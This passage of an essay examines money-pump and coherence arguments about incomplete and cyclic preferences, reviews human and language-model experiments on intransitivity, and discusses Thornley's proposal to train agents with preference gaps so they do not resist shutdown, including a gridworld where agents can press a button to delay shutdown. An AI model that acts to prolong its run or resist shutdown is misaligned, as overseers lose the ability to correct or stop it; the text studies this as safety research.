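The policy doesn't help Mr. S., whose preferences are cyclic. In the Upfront Money Pump, suppose he refuses to pay and then refuses the associate professorship. The policy now forbids the assistant professorship, which he likes less than the job he just refused. He must therefore keep the full professorship, even though he prefers the assistant professorship. So Thornley's objection doesn't weaken the case against strict cycles.

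In its original form, the policy covers only options the agent has already turned down. Suppose an agent holds A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A+, which is A plus a dollar. The policy allows the agent to keep A, even though A+ is strictly better. Thornley later gave a broader rule, which he calls Caprice. The agent compares whole sequences of trades, discards any whose result is strictly worse than another's, and chooses freely among the rest.

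### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump fails, but he thinks the agent should avoid it by keeping the egg. Trading the egg away can't get the agent anything it prefers, and may leave it with A-, which is worse.

His argument for such caution assumes that going on and then taking A- is irrational. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are not at fault, at least one of the two choices must be. Taking A- can't be the mistake, because by then the agent can no longer have the egg for free, and decision-tree separability makes lost options irrelevant. So going on must be the mistake. He adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so going on is a mistake even if the agent then takes the album.

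Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump exploits this caution. The agent starts with the egg, and accepting any offer ends the series. A-- is the egg minus two dollars, and B- is the album minus one dollar. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, and these small payments don't create one.

| Offer | If it accepts | Where refusing may lead | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 to keep the egg | A- | A-- or B | Accept |
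| Pay $2 to keep the egg | A-- | B | Either |
| Swap the egg for the album | B | A or B- | Accept |
| Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | B- | A | Either |

At the last offer, the agent has no preference between A and B-, so it might choose either. If it refuses the album at the third offer, it might end up with B-, and it can't get anything it prefers to B. A cautious agent therefore accepts the album. This makes the second offer in effect a choice between A-- and B, and again the agent might choose either. If it refuses the first offer, it might end up with A--, and it can't get anything it prefers to A-. So it accepts the first offer and pays a dollar, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

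Thornley's policy changes what the agent foresees. After refusing B, it would not take B- at the last offer, and after refusing A-, it would not take A-- at the second. Refusing to pay the first dollar therefore leads to the egg or the album. The egg is better than A- and the album is no worse than A-, so a cautious agent would now refuse to pay.

The dispute is over whether options already given up may affect the present choice. At the last offer, the policy rules out B- because the agent could earlier have had B. If separability holds, rationality can't require this. Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He grants that his pump would fail if rationality required this, but he doesn't see why it would, since the reason for avoiding B- was that the agent could have B instead, and by the last offer it can't.

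### From rationality to prediction

Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but we can't infer from that how an AI will behave. He argues that taking B- at the last offer wouldn't be irrational, not that keeping the egg would be. A machine that always keeps the egg there never acts against a preference and never pays for what it could have had for free. If training removes only behaviour that causes losses, it won't remove this behaviour.

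His position also implies, awkwardly, that going on in the two-step pump is irrational even for an agent that is certain it will then take the album. He acknowledges that this may seem puzzling. The position is an even worse guide to machines, because their tie-breaking rules can be completely reliable.

The weaker point in Thornley's case is the assumption that the agent knows what it will be offered. One of his readers described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Given a choice between A and C, it may take C. It will then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up two cents poorer than if it had taken A at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that knew about the later offers would take A immediately. The reader pointed out that such an agent would even pay a penny to take A immediately, which looks like paying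 to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though it isn't a dominated strategy.

In the same exchange, he said he had become less convinced that advanced AI will know in advance which trades it will be offered. If it doesn't, the money pump works, and there may be a reason to expect transitive preferences. A loss shows irrationality only if the system could have foreseen it, but it can lower the system's score in training either way.

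### Disputes over the word "theorem"

Shah answered the post with a short theorem of his own. Let P(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world x to world y, with a negative number meaning that someone would have to pay the agent. A money pump is a series of moves that returns to its starting point with a positive total payment. If no such series exists, then

P(x, y) > 0 and P(y, z) > 0 imply P(z, x) < 0.

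The proof is that if P(z, x) were zero or more, the total for moving from x to y to z and back to x would be positive.

Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it proves acyclicity, not expected-utility maximisation. Shah had already noted that it assumes completeness, because P assigns a number to every pair of worlds. The theorem also leaves out foresight, since it only adds up the payments for separate moves.

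Shah's complaint was mainly about the definition. He argued that English summaries of theorems always leave out some conditions, and that it's unfair to read them as claiming no other conditions exist. He also said he had already made the substantive point about completeness when he wrote that coherence arguments don't show that an agent must have preferences. Another critic compared the post's title to "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Results about the limits of voting systems, such as Arrow's theorem, also have exceptions, but it would be unhelpful to say they therefore don't exist.

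The title does invite this complaint. But the missing condition, completeness, matters because Thornley thinks an agent could be capable without having complete preferences.

A later post, *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, turns the disputed claim into a precise conjecture, that every strategy in a game that isn't utility maximisation is dominated by another, and gives a counterexample. A player can pass, or play by naming a whole number. Playing loses if the number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. Passing isn't dominated, since any number might lose. To see whether it could maximise expected utility, let g be how much better winning is than passing, and l how much worse losing is. If the player thinks number n has probability p(n) of being the hidden one, the expected advantage of naming n over passing is

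(1 − p(n)) · g − p(n) · l.

There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to one, so some p(n) is small enough to make this positive. Whatever the player's probabilities and utilities, some number therefore has higher expected utility than passing. So passing doesn't maximise expected utility, even though it is undominated.

Unlike Thornley's examples, this one doesn't involve a preferential gap, since the player prefers winning to passing and passing to losing. But it requires infinitely many possibilities, which limits its relevance to real machines. The conjecture holds for single-turn games, by the complete class theorem, and the post leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

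### Whether the gaps survive

Several critics objected that an agent following Thornley's policy effectively has complete preferences. The agent has gaps in its preferences and a memory, but judging by its behavior, it seems to treat the options it can't rank as equal.

Thornley answers with a pattern of choices that complete preferences don't allow. An agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then declines to swap A for B+, a slightly improved B. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it would want B+. If it instead has a preferential gap between A and B, it can refuse B+, and the policy permits all three choices.

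In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) respond to Thornley's proposal to use preference gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. They argue that an agent with such gaps has a reason to get rid of them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new topping. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. John would block a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would block one from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only swaps on offer, a pair that starts with mushroom is stuck with it, though both prefer pepperoni.

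John and David can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Under the contract, John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with another. They set the two probabilities so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with similar gaps in its preferences would also gain by committing to more complete ones.

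They acknowledge that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley's reply centres on this inconsistency. An agent that looks ahead can accept anchovy to get pepperoni, so it avoids the loss without filling the gaps in its preferences. An agent that doesn't look ahead never notices what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

That leaves the case of a short-sighted agent whose preferences somebody else sets in advance. Thornley argues that completing them may not help even then. Suppose half the time an agent that picks A misses a chance to get A+, and the other half an agent that picks B misses a chance to get B+. If it picks A with probability p, its chance of missing out is

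0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6 instead, always picking B reduces the chance to 0.4, but an agent that looked ahead could reduce it to zero.

Still, some trained systems can fairly be described as short-sighted agents whose preferences somebody else sets. Wentworth and Lorell mention training as one process that could complete an agent's preferences in advance, and Thornley concedes that training may make complete preferences hard to avoid. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore works better as a claim about training than about what a capable agent would choose for itself. Wentworth also doubts that we can infer much from small examples with known offers about a world in which an agent can't be sure which trades will come up.

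Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) addresses part of that doubt. He proves that agents using a rule similar to Thornley's never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about events. He also argues that repeated choices under the rule wouldn't gradually eliminate the gaps when the agent can foresee the possible choices. When options arise that it had never considered, some gaps may close, but he proves a limit on how many.

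He gives the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that the mule preferred hay. Wentworth objected that a system's behaviour after it has picked a plan is what matters for shutdown, and that if it then acts as though its preferences were complete, they have in effect become complete at the start. Petersen replied that an agent choosing from A, A+ and B might take B today and A+ when it gets the same choice again, so neither choice reveals a strict preference. He agreed that his rule alone doesn't make an AI willing to shut down.

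Wentworth is right that, within a single plan, an agent with a gap between A and B can look like one that is indifferent between them. But the two differ in what they will pay for before the plan is fixed. The agent with a gap can refuse to pay anything to make B more likely than A, and still refuse when B is improved to B+. The indifferent agent would pay something to make B+ more likely than A.

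Giving up completeness may change an agent's behaviour less than this suggests. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) considers agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It does not care how long it runs, but it could otherwise maximise as effectively as the agents Yudkowsky describes.

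## Whether people and AI models choose in cycles

Mr. S. is invented, but psychologists have spent more than fifty years looking for real people who choose in cycles, as he does. More recently, researchers have tested language models in a similar way.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, predicted that some people would choose in cycles because, much like Mr. S., they ignore small differences on the most important dimension but decide by large ones. Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two candidates' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced candidate. Suppose three candidates score 120, 123 and 126, and the lower a candidate's score, the more experience they have. The employer prefers the first to the second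 and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

To test the prediction, Tversky used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles looked much alike, so he expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize. The discs for a and e looked clearly different, so he expected the same people to choose e over a.

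People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky counted someone as preferring x to y if they chose x over y more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a first session. Tversky kept the eight who usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but preferred gamble e to gamble a. They chose between each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of a session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

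Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test rejected transitivity at the .05 level for five of them. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another participant described Tversky's rule almost exactly when interviewed afterwards. When asked whether the rule might make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

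In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants. Each applicant had a percentile rank for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told the students that ability mattered most but that the ranks might not be perfectly reliable. He kept the 15 students whose initial choices fitted his rule, estimated how large a difference in ability each would ignore, and built five new profiles around that threshold. The students chose between each pair of new profiles three times. Of the triples of choices, 30.7% were intransitive. Tversky's rule predicted 30.2%, while the best-fitting probabilities that obeyed weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%. One student who saw his cycles said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when he heard the rule he called it a reasonable way to choose.

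Tversky was trying to show that reliable cycles can occur, not that they are common. The cycles depended heavily on how he spaced the options. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern in a short test with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability.

He also proved that such cycles don't require anyone to ignore information. Suppose people compare two options feature by feature, give each difference a weight, and add up the weights. With three or more features, their choices are certain to be transitive only if the weight is proportional to the size of the difference. If a large difference gets more than proportional weight on even one feature, some of the possible options form a cycle.

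### Changing rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), objected that people can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having cyclic preferences. Suppose someone's ranking of three options changes from day to day, and each of these rankings applies a third of the time:

| Ranking that day | Choice from a and b | Choice from b and c | Choice from c and a |
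|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | b | a |
| b, c, a | b | b | c |
| c, a, b | a | c | c |

A person whose ranking of a, b and c changes from day to day, but is transitive on any given day, can still show a cycle in their choices overall. Over many days, they might choose a over b two thirds of the time, b over c two thirds of the time, and c over a two thirds of the time. One illustration is a professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she is teaching that day.

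There is a limit to what changing rankings can produce. Whenever a ranks above b and b ranks above c, a must also rank above c. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, then the first two conditions must hold together at least P(a, b) + P(b, c) − 1 of the time, and P(a, c) can't be smaller than that. Rearranged, this is the triangle inequality:

P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1.

In the example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the largest value allowed. But someone who chooses a over b 90% of the time and b over c 90% of the time must choose a over c at least 80% of the time.

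Tversky's first participant breaks this limit. For gambles a, d and e, the sum is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But 20 answers per pair is a small sample, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that departures as large as this participant's could easily arise by chance (p = .34). Six of the eight participants broke the inequality, but the violation was clearly significant for only one and borderline for another. Tversky had also picked all eight because they seemed likely to cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested 18 unscreened students on three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 tests were significant at the 5% level, no more than would be expected by chance, and both came from the same student.

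This is a serious objection to Tversky's analysis, but passing the new test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone has the cyclic preferences a over b over c over a for a third of the time, the reverse cycle for another third, and the ranking a, b, c for the rest. This person chooses a over b, b over c and a over c two thirds of the time each, which satisfies the triangle inequality even though their preferences are cyclic most of the time.

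### People who repeat a cycle

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, looked at whole patterns of choices and whether people repeated them. They gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students, and a version with prizes 100 times as large to another 327. Everyone made each choice twice. If people answer against their real preference with probability e, they switch answers the second time with probability 2e(1 − e), so a switching rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%.

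After allowing for errors in this way, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second really had cyclic preferences among a, c and e. Both groups saw the probabilities as numbers. In a second experiment, some participants saw only pie charts, which was closer to Tversky's method, and the estimate for them was about 6%. Some of Tversky's participants may have been unable to tell neighbouring discs apart.

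Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found many more cycles by designing new lotteries. In their most effective set, each lottery has three equally likely prizes:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 whatever happens.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

In one set of three lotteries, X has a two-thirds chance of paying more than Y, Y has a two-thirds chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a five-ninths chance of paying more than X. Anyone who always picks the likelier winner will choose in a cycle. When 100 students chose between these lotteries, 59% of the response patterns were cycles. But most of those cycles ran the other way, with Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, so picking the likelier winner doesn't explain them. Across ten sets of lotteries, 26.5% of patterns were cycles.

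Disagreement between people with transitive preferences doesn't easily explain the result for this set either. The students chose Z over Y 64.5% of the time, Y over X 71.5% and Z over X only 27%. The triangle inequality applies to groups as well as individuals, and the sum here is 0.645 + 0.715 − 0.27 = 1.09, which is above the limit of 1.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, corrected these data for error and still found convincing cycles in three of the eleven sets he examined. He estimated that 51% of the students had cyclic preferences in the set above, and 18% on average across all the sets. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, took this as general support for the original finding. But Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, found cyclic preferences in only about 3% of a new sample of 220 people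 after the same kind of correction. The article also describes a smaller study in which 22 people made each choice 60 times, and seven of them showed cycles in at least one set some of the time.

The most thorough recent analysis is more favourable to Tversky. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compared several models of choice on his data and four replications. Of the 116 participants, 26 had been screened out early and left no usable data. Models that violate weak stochastic transitivity did best for 29% of the 116 by one statistical method and 35% by another. Models that violate the triangle inequality did best for 16% and 23%. In most of these cases, the best model assumed that people weigh every difference, as in Tversky's theorem, rather than ignoring small ones.

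Ranyard and colleagues also used one set of a person's choices to predict whether that person would violate weak stochastic transitivity in another. About two thirds of the 29 people predicted to violate it did, compared with about 15% of the 31 who weren't. Random error can't easily explain that difference, but changing rankings might, since they can also lead to violations of weak stochastic transitivity. The lower figures for the triangle inequality are therefore better evidence of real cycles.

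It seems likely that most people choose transitively most of the time, and that a minority choose in predictable cycles when the options are designed to produce them. Researchers still dispute the size of this minority. Estimates range from a few per cent to about a third, depending on the gambles and the statistical standard.

These results fit the view that selection removes cycles only where they are harmful. Tversky's participants had presumably never faced his gambles, so neither evolution nor experience would have corrected this particular fault. However, Tversky didn't ask anyone to trade in a circle, so his experiments don't show that the same people would have paid to end up with what they already had. Someone who noticed the circle might well have stopped trading.

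### Cycles in language models

Language models also vary in their answers to the same question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a model's choice as a distribution over the two options rather than a single answer, and notes that such variation is not irrational in itself. Researchers therefore have to decide, as Tversky did, how often a model must pick one option before they count the choice as a preference.

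In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders to estimate the probability of each choice. They then calculated how likely three randomly chosen outcomes were to form a cycle.

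A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Cycles were also rarer in models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

We would expect this trend from Yudkowsky's argument, but outcomes chosen at random are an easy test, because many of them will differ greatly in appeal and hardly anyone cycles among options like that. Tversky had to space his gambles carefully to produce cycles, and his participants might have looked as consistent as the models if he had asked them about random outcomes instead. A model could follow his rule and still score below 1%. A harder test would give models options like his, which differ in several ways and by small steps.

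Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more complete preferences, but their evidence is that these models choose more decisively. Completeness doesn't require decisiveness, since it allows indifference. A definite answer also doesn't rule out a preferential gap when the model has to say "A" or "B". Regenwetter and colleagues made the same complaint about experiments on people, in which forced choice makes every answer look as if it came from complete preferences. To look for a gap, a researcher would at least have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changed.

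Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, took more care over wording. They asked seven models to compare pairs of items in four tasks, each with 50 items: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question, and assigned the option labels at random.

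One test of AI models uses strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than Tversky's. If a model chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Choices based on a single ranking with independent random noise always satisfy this condition. Nearly all the models violated it on every task by more than such noise could explain, and violations remained when the wording and order stayed fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

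This does not contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. A model that chooses x over y 70% of the time, y over z 70% and x over z 60% violates the strict condition without choosing in a cycle. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models switch between several transitive rankings, like the professor who teaches in different buildings. In many cases, this account predicted new answers better than a single ranking did.

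The results show no simple link between capability and having a single ranking. Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the larger models tested, needed one ranking for the car dilemmas and both factual tasks, but about three for the jokes. The much smaller OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five for city populations. Questions about population have right answers, so some of these rankings probably reflect shaky knowledge rather than competing values. All seven models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show whether the most capable systems still choose in cycles.

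Sensitivity to wording may matter more than cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that transitivity is high across the models it studies and that all of them prefer more to less. But it contrasts this coherence with how the models respond to economically irrelevant features of a question. If a model prefers A to B under one description and B to A under another, someone who controls the descriptions could charge it for a swap and then charge it again to swap back. The model would lose money even if its preferences were transitive under each description. Averaging over different wordings, as these studies often do, can hide this sensitivity.

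Researchers could test exploitability directly by giving a model something of value, telling it which trades were coming, and checking what it had left at the end. Asking a model about its preferences can't replace this test or answer Shah's objection. If his twitching robot could answer questions, it might rank all 500 outcomes without a cycle, even though all it does is twitch.

### Training agents to have gaps

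Thornley wants to create preferential gaps by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (courses of events up to shutdown) of the same length. Such an agent should work well while it runs but not give up anything to run longer.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and four colleagues tried this on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. An agent can press a button to delay its shutdown, which gives it time to reach other coins. It goes through the same grid many times, and its reward for each run is

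(value of coins collected ÷ the most it could collect in a run of that length) × discount.

The discount makes the reward smaller the more often the agent has already chosen that length. The division prevents a long run from earning extra reward just because more coins are within reach. Since the agent can't remember its earlier runs, its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random and then collect as many coins as it can in that time.

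The agents learned to do very nearly that. Agents rewarded only for collecting coins also collected them efficiently, but they settled on one length.

The grid experiment is evidence that training doesn't always push agents towards complete preferences. But the researchers designed the reward to produce this behaviour, whereas Wentworth and Lorell were worried about training that rewards results. A company that trains an agent on long tasks may reward it for staying switched on until it finishes, and the experiment doesn't show which influence would be stronger.

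Choosing at random also doesn't show whether an agent has a gap in its preferences or is indifferent. For shutdown, a more important test is whether the agent would give up some of its coins to change how long it is likely to run.
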